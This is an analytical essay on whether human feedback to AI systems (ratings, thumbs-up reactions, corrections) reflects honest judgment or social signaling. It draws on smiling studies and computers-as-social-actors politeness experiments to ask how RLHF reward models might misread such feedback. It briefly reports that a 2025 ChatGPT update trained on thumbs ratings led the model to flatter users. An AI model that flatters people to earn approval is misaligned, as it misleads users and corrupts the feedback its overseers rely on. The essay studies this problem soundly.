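# Human feedback to AI as social signaling: what ratings, reactions and corrections report, and how reward learning can model them

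## Feedback to AI systems and how it could be a social signal

Human feedback to an AI system is anything people convey about its output after seeing it, such as a score, a thumbs-up, a complaint or a rewritten sentence. Companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) collect this feedback in bulk and train their models on it, usually assuming that it records what the person thought of the output. Research on human expression gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Bowlers, for instance, smile far more at their friends than at the pins, even after a good roll. People may likewise use a thumbs-up to signal something to someone, and a model trained on such feedback would then learn something other than which answers were good.

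### Ratings, reactions and corrections

Ratings and comparisons come mostly from paid annotators, who read a prompt and either score an answer, say from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), laboratories buy these judgments from specialist vendors, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 over about six weeks, and the annotators follow long written instructions about what counts as good. Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but trainers mostly use only which answer was preferred.

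Reactions are the thumbs, hearts and other one-tap symbols that ordinary users leave on a chatbot's answer, without pay or instructions. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with AI features and found requests for feedback in 32, most often as a pair of thumbs. Users rarely respond to these requests. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) over nine weeks. Developers can still train models on these reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT introduced, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people.

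People write corrections when an answer falls short. Most come from users in the middle of a conversation, though annotators sometimes rewrite answers too. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts them into rephrasing the request, pointing out the error, pointing it out and supplying the fix, and asking for clarification. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies comparisons as evaluative and corrections as instructive, since correcting requires imagining a better output, not just recognizing one.

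Corrections contain real information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers that real users had complained about. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it was given the complaint and in 70% when it was not. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Another model judged the revisions, and its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. But a model that sorted the complaints classified only 47.9% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan is adding a preference rather than pointing out a mistake.

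Written feedback is scarce too. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which 38,992 contained any. It also cites research on organizations, where people give detailed feedback only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, time and social downsides. So people who give a chatbot feedback probably have a reason, which may not be the quality of its answer.

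### How RLHF turns comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made comparisons so valuable. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how well people would score the answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Laboratories now also train models in other ways, such as on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, human preferences contribute mostly style, which is also where one would expect manners to matter most.

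The formula that links choices to scores goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that an annotator chooses A. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. We can also use the formula to infer the gap from votes. If 73% of annotators choose A, the inferred gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

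Very few pairs of answers get enough votes for that calculation, so developers fit the scores to the whole dataset instead. Each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to that choice. If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, a vote for A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a vote for B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty, and the network can then score answers that nobody has compared.

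### What the formula leaves out

The right-hand side of that formula contains only the two scores, so the same two answers should split the votes the same way whether or not a supervisor is reading along, and whether or not the annotator believes the AI will learn from the vote.

Reward learning, which infers from human behavior a score that developers then train an AI to raise, treats the other kinds of feedback the same way. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes each kind as a constraint. A rating equals the score, a chosen output scores at least as high as the rejected one, and a corrected output scores at least as high as the original. None of the constraints accounts for an audience. Practitioners know that this is a simplification. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists influences besides quality that end up in the single score, including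 the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and the framing of the comparison.

A comparison depends only on the difference between how an annotator judges two answers, so being equally kind to both does not affect it. But if the annotator is kinder to one answer because it apologizes nicely or shows visible effort, the difference grows, the reward model learns that kindness as quality, and the last stage of RLHF then produces more apologies. Thumbs ratings lack this partial protection because there is no second answer to cancel out the kindness.

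### One thumbs-up, five explanations

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to shorten a letter to a client. The new version is shorter and a bit stiff. He presses thumbs-up and closes the window.

He may simply think the letter is good. His feedback would then be an honest report, meaning feedback that depends only on what the person thinks of the AI's output.

A user may be polite to a chatbot that did what they asked. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which describes a small model that learns from its users' reactions, accounts for this by having a language model filter the reactions before anything gets a score. The filter sets aside reactions that thank the small model for its effort rather than for the result, along with sarcasm, hedging and silence.

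Users may rate a response partly as self-presentation, to make others, or themselves, see them in a certain light. For example, an employer may keep logs, and a user who rates everything down looks hard to please. The closest evidence is about what people type rather than how they rate. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share one chatbot account, found that some users avoided topics, toned down intimacy or wrote more formally because a co-user might read the chat. Ratings are usually less visible to other people than chats on a shared account. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) observe in *Constraining Participation* that feedback in ChatGPT goes only from the individual user to the company, and some of the 13 eBay users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed doubted that product teams would read their feedback. So when self-presentation does influence a thumbs-up, the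 observer may be largely imaginary.

A user may give a good rating to an answer he finds mediocre because the last four versions were too long, this one is short, and he wants more like it. His rating is then a teaching signal, which is feedback someone chooses to change what the AI does later rather than to describe what it just did. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, many of them early enthusiasts, and asked the 152 who had written comments through the feedback window for their main reason. The most common reason was to contribute to AI development. This doesn't quite show whether they were teaching or reporting, because someone who wants to help the developers may think an accurate verdict helps most. Teaching differs from reporting only when the person exaggerates, or rewards an improvement when the result is still poor.

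A thumbs-up may instead be a ritual goodbye that carries little information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot often leave a heart to close a conversation warmly.

Feedback is a social signal when someone gives it at least partly for its effect on whoever sees or receives it. A thumbs-up given out of politeness, for self-presentation, to teach or as a ritual is a social signal in this sense. The audience is whoever the person has in mind, which may be the AI, its maker, an employer, other people or an imagined observer. A person can have several motives at once, and the log records the same thumbs-up whatever they are. Even a user who tries to report honestly may judge the wrong thing. Frik and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether the thumbs below an output were for rating that output or the whole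 feature.

What separates the five explanations is what would change the man's behavior. Convince him that nobody will ever trace the thumb to him, and self-presentation before others should fade. If he learns that the system no longer trains on feedback, he has no reason to teach it, and if the button appears only in the middle of the conversation there is no goodbye to say. His opinion of the letter stays the same through all of this, so an honest report should too. (He might stop pressing the button at all, which is a difficulty for anyone who tries the experiment on thumbs.)

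Truly private opinions are hard to collect. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) had people chat with an AI and write down, separately from their messages to it, where and why each answer satisfied them or didn't. These notes weren't meant for the AI, but participants still had an audience because they had been told that the researchers would evaluate the quality of the notes.

### Lying, slips and having no opinion

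The man is being polite rather than lying. A liar wants someone to believe something false, and a few users do rate dishonestly to mislead a system. When people are being polite, both sides normally know the convention, so a host who hears "lovely dinner" at the door does not take it as a review. A reward model does not account for this convention unless someone builds it in, so its scores can be wrong even when nobody meant to mislead.

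A social signal also differs from random error, such as a slip of the finger or a skipped line. If one annotator in ten presses the wrong button, a 73% majority for A shrinks to 68% and the inferred gap falls from 1 to about 0.8, but A stays ahead, and more votes make that clearer. Suppose instead that 40% of annotators prefer the warmer of two answers, and that a quarter of all annotators pick the warmer one out of courtesy, whatever they think. The warmer answer then wins with 55% of the votes, and collecting more votes makes this wrong result look more certain.

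Some people who give ratings have no opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched a public dataset for cases in which one annotator had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and attributed 25 to non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding a view. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The man with the letter, by contrast, does have a view, which is that the letter is a bit stiff, but his thumbs-up doesn't show it.

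Having no opinion and answering for social reasons can overlap. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that survey researchers think people without opinions answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, which are both social motives. The two problems still call for different tests. Asking the same question twice will often expose an annotator who has no view, but not one who is polite every time, because the polite annotator's ratings will be consistent.

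Two questions follow: how large the social part of feedback is, for which people and under which conditions, and what a learner should do about it. A learner here is any person or program that has to work out from feedback what people want. Subtracting the social part is not obviously right, because a teaching signal may be more useful for training than a bare verdict, and people might also stand by some of their public courtesy in private.

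## What research on smiling shows about expression and audience

Psychologists who study smiles and developers who read thumbs-ups both want to know whether the signal reflects how a person feels or is directed at somebody. Smiles are easier to study, because a researcher can compare people who are about equally pleased with and without company. Any difference in their smiling is an audience effect, which *Putting the Social in Emotions* (2025) defines as a change in behavior that comes from believing another person may be watching.

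### Bowlers, fans and medalists

Bowlers have their backs to their friends when the ball hits the pins and turn round a few seconds later, so bowling separates the moment of pleasure from the moment of facing company. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, used this delay to test an idea from the study of animal behavior. Monkeys and apes bare their teeth at their own kind to signal appeasement and friendliness, and Kraut, in *Why Bowlers Smile*, compares the human smile to that display.

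Kraut and Johnston's first study covered 1,793 balls. Bowlers often smiled while looking at other people and talking to them, but not necessarily after a spare or a strike. In the second study, of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins but often smiled while facing their friends. The researchers then looked at 3,726 faces at a hockey game, where fans smiled when they were interacting with one another and also when something went well for their team. Finally, they watched 663 pedestrians, who smiled much more when they were talking to someone but only slightly more in nice weather than in unpleasant weather.

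Kraut and Johnston did not ask anyone how they felt, so turning to one's friends may simply have been the happier moment. Later researchers did ask. Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda (1995) studied Olympic gold medalists at the awards ceremony. The medalists who described their feelings afterwards remembered being about as happy while waiting behind the podium as while greeting the crowd. Ruiz-Belda and colleagues (2003) returned to bowling and added soccer fans, looking at people who reported being happy after a strike or a goal. *Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, 2014) brings together the smiling rates from all three studies.

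| People observed | Smiling while interacting | Smiling otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers, 1979 | 42% | 4% |
| Hockey fans, 1979 | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians, 1979 | 62% | 12% |
| Gold medalists, 1995 | up to 76% of the time | 10% waiting, 3% during the anthem |
| Bowlers, 2003 | 78% | 9% |
| Soccer fans, 2003 | 70% | 7% |

The anthem figure is weak evidence, because people know they should look solemn during an anthem, but that doesn't explain the 10% figure from behind the podium. The medalists also had time to smile in both quiet periods, which averaged about 20 seconds each.

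Matsumoto and Willingham disputed these findings in 2006. They examined a professional photographer's pictures of judo fighters at the Athens Olympics and found that 29 of 40 fighters gave a Duchenne smile on winning a gold- or bronze-medal match. A Duchenne smile involves the muscle around the eye as well as the mouth, and many researchers treat it as the mark of real enjoyment. Matsumoto and Willingham argued that these first expressions come too early for the social situation to affect them.

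Crivelli and colleagues responded by using video, so their data did not depend on when a photographer pressed the shutter. They coded the faces of 174 judo winners frame by frame for the first five to seven seconds after the match. Only 33 gave a Duchenne smile, and 31 of them were gesturing to the audience at the time. Most of the winners who gestured to the audience did not smile. They conclude that an audience is necessary but not sufficient for a Duchenne smile, and that happiness does not predict one.

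The second half of that conclusion is stronger than their data support. In the larger of their two samples, interacting with the audience multiplied the odds of a Duchenne smile by about 6, and winning a medal multiplied them by about 2.6. The medal's effect narrowly missed statistical significance, but that doesn't show it was zero. Twenty medalists in the smaller sample also rated their happiness from 0 to 7. Those who had smiled averaged 6.3, and those who hadn't averaged 5.3. The difference could be chance in so small a group, but it is in the direction we would expect if happiness contributes to smiling.

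Field studies also can't establish whether company causes smiling, because the people being observed choose when to face others. A judo fighter who already feels like smiling may turn to the crowd to share it. To test whether company produces the smile, a researcher has to control who has company.

### A friend in another room

Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, did this with 64 students. Each watched a 13-minute tape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a Steve Martin comedy sketch. Sixteen students came to the laboratory alone and watched alone. The other 48 each brought a friend, and Fridlund divided them among three situations. Some watched with the friend in the next seat. Some watched alone, believing that the friend was watching the same tape in another room. The rest also watched alone, but believed that the friend was down the hall taking psychological tests. (In fact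 these absent friends were in the control room, following the experiment.)

Electrodes on the students' cheeks measured activity in the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth. Fridlund told the students that the electrodes recorded brain waves, and he added dummy electrodes on the head and hand to make this believable. Afterwards the students rated how happy they had felt during the tape, from 0 to 100. The table gives the typical muscle activity in microvolts, converted from the logarithms that Fridlund reports.

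| Where the friend was | Left cheek | Right cheek | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friend came | 15 | 20 | 58 |
| Taking tests down the hall | 18 | 20 | 61 |
| Watching the same tape in another room | 27 | 26 | 54 |
| In the next seat | 27 | 27 | 65 |

Students who thought a friend was watching elsewhere smiled as much as students sitting beside a friend, and clearly more than students who came alone. They also gave the lowest happiness ratings of the four groups, though the differences in happiness could have been due to chance. Across all 64 students, the viewing situation predicted smiling, but rated happiness did not.

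Fridlund argues that the students were smiling for an implicit audience, one that is absent but imagined. He notes that people talk to someone who has just left the room, smile to themselves before walking into the office, and scold houseplants and golf balls. On this view, being alone does not remove the audience, and what the imagined person is doing may also matter. The evidence that the imagined person's activity matters is thin. Students whose friend was taking tests smiled a little more than students who came alone and a little less than students whose friend was watching the tape, but neither difference was statistically reliable, and Fridlund warns against relying on them.

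The students who came alone are harder for Fridlund to explain, because they also smiled far more during the tape than before it. He suggests that they may have been thinking of other friends, or that they suspected someone was observing them, as people in psychology laboratories often do. But an imagined companion can account for any solitary smile. Fridlund accepts that nobody can rule out imagined company completely, and replies that an experimenter can still vary how much of it there is and see whether smiling changes with it. That is a fair defense of the comparison between groups, but it leaves open why the solitary students smiled at all.

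He also described the experiment to 24 undergraduates and 5 graduate students specializing in faces and emotion, and asked them to predict the results. Both groups wrongly expected that a friend in the room would produce much more smiling than a friend elsewhere, and that the people who smiled more would be happier.

Audience effects on smiling start early. Jones and colleagues (1991), in *An Audience Effect on Smile Production in 10-Month-Old Infants*, found that babies' smiles depended on whether they had an audience, and that emotion did not appear to explain the difference. Taught politeness probably doesn't explain it either, since babies that young have presumably had little instruction in manners.

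### Readouts and tools

Psychologists have two main theories of what a smile is. The better known comes from Paul Ekman, who holds that each basic emotion has its own facial expression and that feeling the emotion triggers it. People then edit the expression in public according to display rules, conventions about when to tone down, exaggerate or hide a feeling. Someone disappointed by a present, for example, smiles because a display rule requires it. On this theory, expressions are least edited when people are alone. *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays* (Young, 2018) reports that 80% of emotion researchers in one poll supported the idea of universal expressions of emotion.

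Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli, the first author of the judo studies, defend the other theory. They hold that a facial expression is a tool for influencing someone. A smile invites the other person to play or be friends, a scowl presses them to give way, and a pout asks for help. On this account, happy people smile more only because they are more inclined to seek company. Someone who smiles at a new colleague without feeling happy is not faking, because the smile is an invitation. They also think a person is a single self who uses facial expressions much as he uses words, rather than an authentic inner self at odds with a public self that manages impressions.

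Display rules can explain why a bowler smiles at his friends. They less easily explain why he hardly ever smiles when he has just made a strike and is still facing the pins, since he has a reason to be happy and nobody to hide it from. A defender of the readout theory can reply that he is still concentrating, or that a strike is too small a pleasure to make him smile, but those replies are less convincing for the Olympic medalists.

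Social facilitation is a third possible explanation for the smiles. *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience* (2022) uses the term for an effect, found even in cockroaches, in which the mere presence of others raises arousal and strengthens whatever an animal was already going to do. If social facilitation caused the smiles, a friend in the next seat should have had a much stronger effect than a friend down the hall, but Fridlund found no difference.

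### How much emotion still explains

A purely social account has trouble explaining why the hockey fans in Kraut and Johnston's own study smiled after events that favored their team as well as when they were socially involved. Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995), in *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State*, tested Fridlund's claim more rigorously by varying how social the situation was, how strong the material was, and how well the viewer knew the audience. All three factors affected people's expressions, and the effect of each depended on the others.

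The form of a smile also carries information about feeling. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) filmed women while they watched pleasant films alone and while they talked to another person. In both situations, their smiles of enjoyment were smoother and varied less in duration than their other smiles, and observers who saw the recordings could pick out the enjoyment smiles more often than chance. So even if how often people smile depends on their company, smiles that come with enjoyment may still differ from those that don't.

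Some smiling doesn't seem to depend on being seen. In *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity* (2019), participants looked at a live person who either smiled at them or kept a neutral face. They returned the smile whether or not they believed the person could see them. Returning a smile may therefore be closer to a reflex than to a message, though someone who thinks of facial expressions as tools could answer that a live person is an audience even when participants believe that person can't see them.

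The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, examined how often six emotions, including happiness, occur with the facial expressions that Ekman's theory predicts. On a scale where 1 means always, the average was .13 for complete expressions and .23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was .30. They concluded that the emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions.

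Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also object that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement, the feeling most closely associated with smiling.

Both sides can be right about the size of the effect because they judge it by different standards. A correlation of .30 is large for social psychology, but it means that differences in feeling account for only about 9% of the differences in expression. Faces therefore carry some information about emotion, but far too little to tell from one face how happy a person is. Schuetzwohl and Reisenzein, who study surprise, place smiling about midway between the theories because other people's presence seems to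 bring it out as strongly as emotion does.

### Different audiences, different effects

Whether an audience makes people smile more can depend on who is watching. *Smiling in Pain* (2013) reports an experiment in which people received painful heat alone, with their partner present or with an experimenter present. They smiled in 19% of the painful trials overall. They smiled most in front of their partner and less in front of the experimenter.

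People may also be more likely to hide bad feelings from strangers than from people they know. *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Lee and Wagner, in which people talked about good and bad experiences either alone or in front of a stranger. With the stranger present, they showed more positive emotion about the good experiences and less negative emotion about the bad ones. The 2024 study instead paired people with friends, relatives or romantic partners, had them watch amusing and frightening scenes, and found no such difference between positive and negative expressions. The two experiments also used different tasks, so the explanation that people are more polite around strangers is plausible but untested.

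The effect of company on smiling can also differ between groups of people. In *Children’s Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* (2016), Dutch and Chinese children played a computer game alone or in pairs. After a win, the researchers recorded smiles from 12 Dutch children playing alone and 12 playing in pairs. For the Chinese children, the numbers were 4 alone and 19 in pairs. An average over both groups would have described neither accurately, although the groups were small and one experiment with children can't establish a general difference between two countries.

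### From faces to ratings

A smile takes a fraction of a second and costs nothing, and the person it is for sees it at once. An annotator's verdict is slow and paid for, and usually nobody is watching. The size of the bowling effect therefore tells us nothing about the size of any audience effect on ratings. The evidence from apes and infants doesn't carry over either, because it concerns how smiling arose, and nobody is born pressing thumbs-up. (Some researchers do train agents on people's facial expressions, and for them the smiling studies apply directly.)

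The thumbs and hearts that ordinary users leave are more like a bowler's smile than a paid annotator's required answer, since users can leave them out and nearly always do. If an audience affects these reactions, it may first affect whether people react at all. A company that made users feel that someone was reading might get more thumbs-ups without anyone's opinion changing, because pleased users who used to close the window would now press the button.

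The most serious difficulty for the analogy is that having an audience changed people's expressions in the smiling experiments but had little effect on their ratings. Fridlund's students smiled more when they had company, but their happiness scores did not reliably change. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* (2023) describes an experiment in which people smelled pleasant and unpleasant odors. Their faces were easy to read when they knew someone was watching and much less so when the researchers filmed them secretly, yet they rated the strong odors about the same either way. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, found something similar when they interviewed people online for a mock job. Participants responded differently during the interview depending on whether they were told the interviewer was a human or a computer, but this did not change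 how they rated the interviewer afterwards.

Scoring a chatbot's answer is more like filling in one of those rating sheets than like smiling. The most direct reading of this research is therefore that an audience has fairly little effect on ratings, and that social signaling is a bigger concern with spontaneous reactions.

I would not rest much on that reading.

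## Whether people are polite to the machine they rate

Fridlund's students rated their own happiness, so their scores couldn't offend anyone. But someone who rates a chatbot's answer is judging the chatbot that seems to be asking for the rating. People answer differently when the person asking is also the person being judged. Most diners, for example, tell the chef that the food was good even if it wasn't. If people are as polite to machines, the AI itself may be the audience for some of the feedback it receives.

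### The mayor's question

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers have no feelings. This became known as the computers-are-social-actors hypothesis. They reasoned that people evolved to respond socially to whatever uses words and takes turns, because for nearly all of human history anything that acted socially was a person. They thought the response was unconscious and that experience with computers would not remove it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, still presents the hypothesis as a useful starting point for studying politeness toward AI.

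The test comes from a rule of manners. Reeves and Nass illustrate it with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who used to ask people, "How am I doing?" Most people would tell Koch to his face that he was doing well but give a pollster a franker answer. The answers Koch heard would also be more alike, since everyone would be saying something nice.

Reeves and Nass tested whether people are polite to a computer when they rate it. In their first experiment, 22 people worked one at a time at a computer that taught them 20 facts about Americans, tested them and then displayed a message praising its own performance. Half of them rated the computer on that same computer, and the other half answered identical questions about it on a second one across the room. Those who stayed at the first computer rated it higher on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. The results were similar when the researchers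 replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and when they used speech instead of text.

When the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, every participant denied having been polite to a computer. If this politeness is unconscious, surveys that ask people whether they rate a chatbot leniently will miss it.

Reeves and Nass argue that the participants were not being polite to the programmer. They report that nobody mentioned thinking of the programmer, and that people who had used two computers assumed one person had programmed both. Courtesy toward that person should have raised the ratings on both machines equally. This is a good argument, but it also means the experiment can't detect courtesy toward a programmer, a company or the researchers, because that would raise ratings on every device and leave no difference between them.

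### Large effects from small groups

*Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), the standard reference for the effect, reports two experiments with 30 people each. In each, ten people rated the computer they had worked with on that same computer, ten rated it on another computer and ten rated it on paper. Ratings given on the original computer were higher in every comparison, with effect sizes from d = 1.07 to d = 2.06.

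The effect size d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If d is 0, a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other half the time. If d is 1.07, a random member of the higher-scoring group does so about 78% of the time, and if d is 2.06, about 93%. A typical effect in social psychology has a d of around 0.4, which corresponds to 62%.

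Effects this large are hard to interpret when each group has only ten people. A difference between two groups of ten reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if d is about 0.94 or higher. If the true effect were 0.2, the experiment would usually find no significant difference, and when it did find one, the estimate would be almost five times too large. Journals prefer significant results, so published estimates from small experiments tend to be inflated. They are also imprecise. An estimate of 1.07 from two groups of ten is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 2.0.

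Luck alone probably doesn't explain the results either, because if the true effect were 0.2, two experiments of this size would both be significant less than 1% of the time. So either those students really were very polite to computers, or the researchers published a favorable selection of what they tried. Larger experiments are needed to find out which.

### Talking figures and robots

If social cues bring out politeness, people should be more polite to a machine with a face and a body than to a screen of text. In *Media Equation Revisited* (Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, a life-sized virtual character. Max then asked some of them for ratings, while others filled in a paper questionnaire, either facing Max or in another room. People rated Max's competence higher when Max asked than when they used paper in front of him (d = 0.66). Ratings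 of friendliness, naturalness and activity did not differ reliably.

One significant scale out of four is weak support, because four independent tests have about a one in five chance of producing at least one false positive. It is also odd that the reliable difference was with the questionnaire people filled in facing Max, since they should have felt freest to criticize him from another room.

In an experiment with real robots at the Bundeswehr University Munich in 2017 and 2018, 107 students with a military background talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper asked about their favorite color and announced a plan to paint the laboratory's bare walls glitter-pink. The students then rated Pepper aloud, answering questions from Pepper itself, a different robot or a tablet.

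On a five-point scale, Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked the questions, 2.78 when the other robot did and 3.09 when the tablet did. Conversation quality averaged 4.16, 4.13 and 4.36, respectively. The tablet, which had the fewest social cues, received the highest average on both measures, but none of the differences was reliable.

The researchers consider several reasons for this. There may be no effect, or one too small to matter. The chat may have been too short and pleasant to call for white lies, and young, mostly male military students may not behave like other people. The robots may also not have felt like company. Students had a stronger sense that someone was with them when Pepper asked than when the tablet did, but the other robot did not reliably differ from the tablet. Finally, the researchers had planned the study to detect a fairly large effect, and detecting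 one of typical size would have taken about 222 people. They suspect that the early experiments overestimated the effect, but still advise using a separate device when accuracy is very important.

Survey respondents admit more to a computer than to a human interviewer, and Tourangeau (2001) discusses the argument that a human-like interface could bring social desirability bias back. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2003) added social cues such as pictures and voices to two web surveys and a telephone survey, each with more than 1,000 people, and measured how favorably respondents described themselves. Only one effect across the three studies was significant, and it was very small. This evidence is indirect, because presenting oneself well to a machine is different from rating the machine kindly. But the samples were large enough to detect effects that the laboratory experiments would have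 missed.

Aharoni and Fridlund also found that participants in mock job interviews did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer labeled human than one labeled a computer.

### Phones, websites and the original script

The experiment assumes that people think of a second device as a separate party, which may be wrong. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) varied both the computer and the website in an experiment with 72 people. Changing the computer made no significant difference, but changing the website did. If this result holds up, people may be polite to the program they are using rather than to the computer it runs on. That would matter for chatbots, because users normally rate an answer on the page where it appeared.

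Carolus and colleagues (2018) had 108 people use a smartphone and then rate it on that phone, on another phone or on their own. Ratings given on the same phone and on another phone were nearly identical, but those given on people's own phones were harsher. The researchers attribute this to people feeling close to their own phone and answering more honestly on it. Alternatively, holding their own phone may simply remind people of what they prefer about it.

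In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002), 25 participants tried out handheld computers or a smartphone. They listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of what politeness would predict. Their performance on the tasks seemed to explain their attitudes much better than the device's presence did.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) is the closest repetition of the original experiment. It followed the published script with 132 people, including the facts about American culture, the fake test on which everybody got 8 of 12 questions right, and the messages in which the computer praised itself. In the original, the average rating was 5.6 when people gave it on the computer they were rating and 4.5 when they gave it on another one. Heyselaar found 5.7 in both cases. Ratings given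 on the same computer were also no more alike than those given on another one, so the second sign of politeness was missing too.

The table lists the effects that have estimates. A positive number means that people rated a machine higher when they gave the rating on that machine or to it.

| Experiment | People | Compared with | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass, Moon and Carney | 30 in each of two | Another computer or paper | 1.07 to 2.06 | 0.1 to 2.0 for the smallest |
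| Hoffmann and colleagues, competence | 63 | Paper, facing Max | 0.66 | – |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | 72 | Another website | 0.49 | 0.02 to 0.96 |
| Carolus and colleagues | 108 | Another phone | Near 0 | −0.31 to 0.62 |
| Carolus and colleagues | 108 | Own phone | 0.57 | 0.10 to 1.04 |
| Munich, likability | 107 | Another robot | 0.41 | −0.07 to 0.88 |
| Munich, likability | 107 | Tablet | −0.06 | −0.54 to 0.41 |
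| Munich, conversation quality | 107 | Another robot | 0.07 | −0.40 to 0.54 |
| Munich, conversation quality | 107 | Tablet | −0.38 | −0.86 to 0.10 |
| Heyselaar | 132 | Another computer | −0.03 | −0.37 to 0.31 |

Heyselaar notes that people now take it for granted that computers share data, so her participants may have thought the second computer was connected to the first and been polite on both. Her two averages are close to the original "polite" score of 5.6 rather than the "honest" 4.5. This is at most weak evidence of politeness, because Dutch students in 2022 may simply have liked the tutoring more than Stanford students did in the 1990s.

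Her preferred explanation is novelty. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a machine that tutored them and commented on its own work was new to them. She notes that later experiments tended to find social responses only when the technology was new to people. But two of the results above suggest that novelty is not enough to produce the effect, though it may be necessary. None of Goldstein and colleagues' participants had used a handheld computer before, and only 5 of the 107 Munich students had ever taken part in a robot experiment, yet neither group was reliably more polite to the device.

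### Politeness toward chatbots

Nobody appears to have published the same test with a present-day chatbot, in which some users would rate a conversation when the chatbot asks and others would rate it elsewhere. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's result but predicts that the hypothesis will hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. The experiments with robots and surveys give reason to doubt that stronger cues are enough. But the old null results may not carry over to present-day chatbots, because Pepper worked through a fixed list of questions and no machine in these experiments could discuss a user's divorce or repeatedly revise a letter.

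Ratings of AI interviewers come close to the missing test but don't supply it. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had an AI interview people in Germany about migration, by voice or text, and collected data from 571 respondents. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as a standard survey. But they gave these ratings in a separate questionnaire, and no comparison group rated the interview to the AI itself, so the scores could be sincere or just polite. The scores also leave out people who gave up partway.

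There is much more evidence about how people phrase requests. In a mid-2025 YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, reported in KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, 43% said they always or often say "please" or "thank you" to AI, and 17% said they never do.

Polite users give different reasons for their manners. In TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, a December 2024 survey of about 1,000 people in the United States and Britain, more than 80% of the polite users in each country said it was nice or the right thing to do. The rest, just under a fifth, said they were worried about an AI uprising. Because these two reasons cover all the polite users, respondents seem to have had no option to say that politeness gets better answers. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* suggests that many people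 believe it does. In that July 2025 survey of 2,189 British adults, 36% thought politeness made a helpful output more likely, and 64% disagreed that AI can feel emotion.

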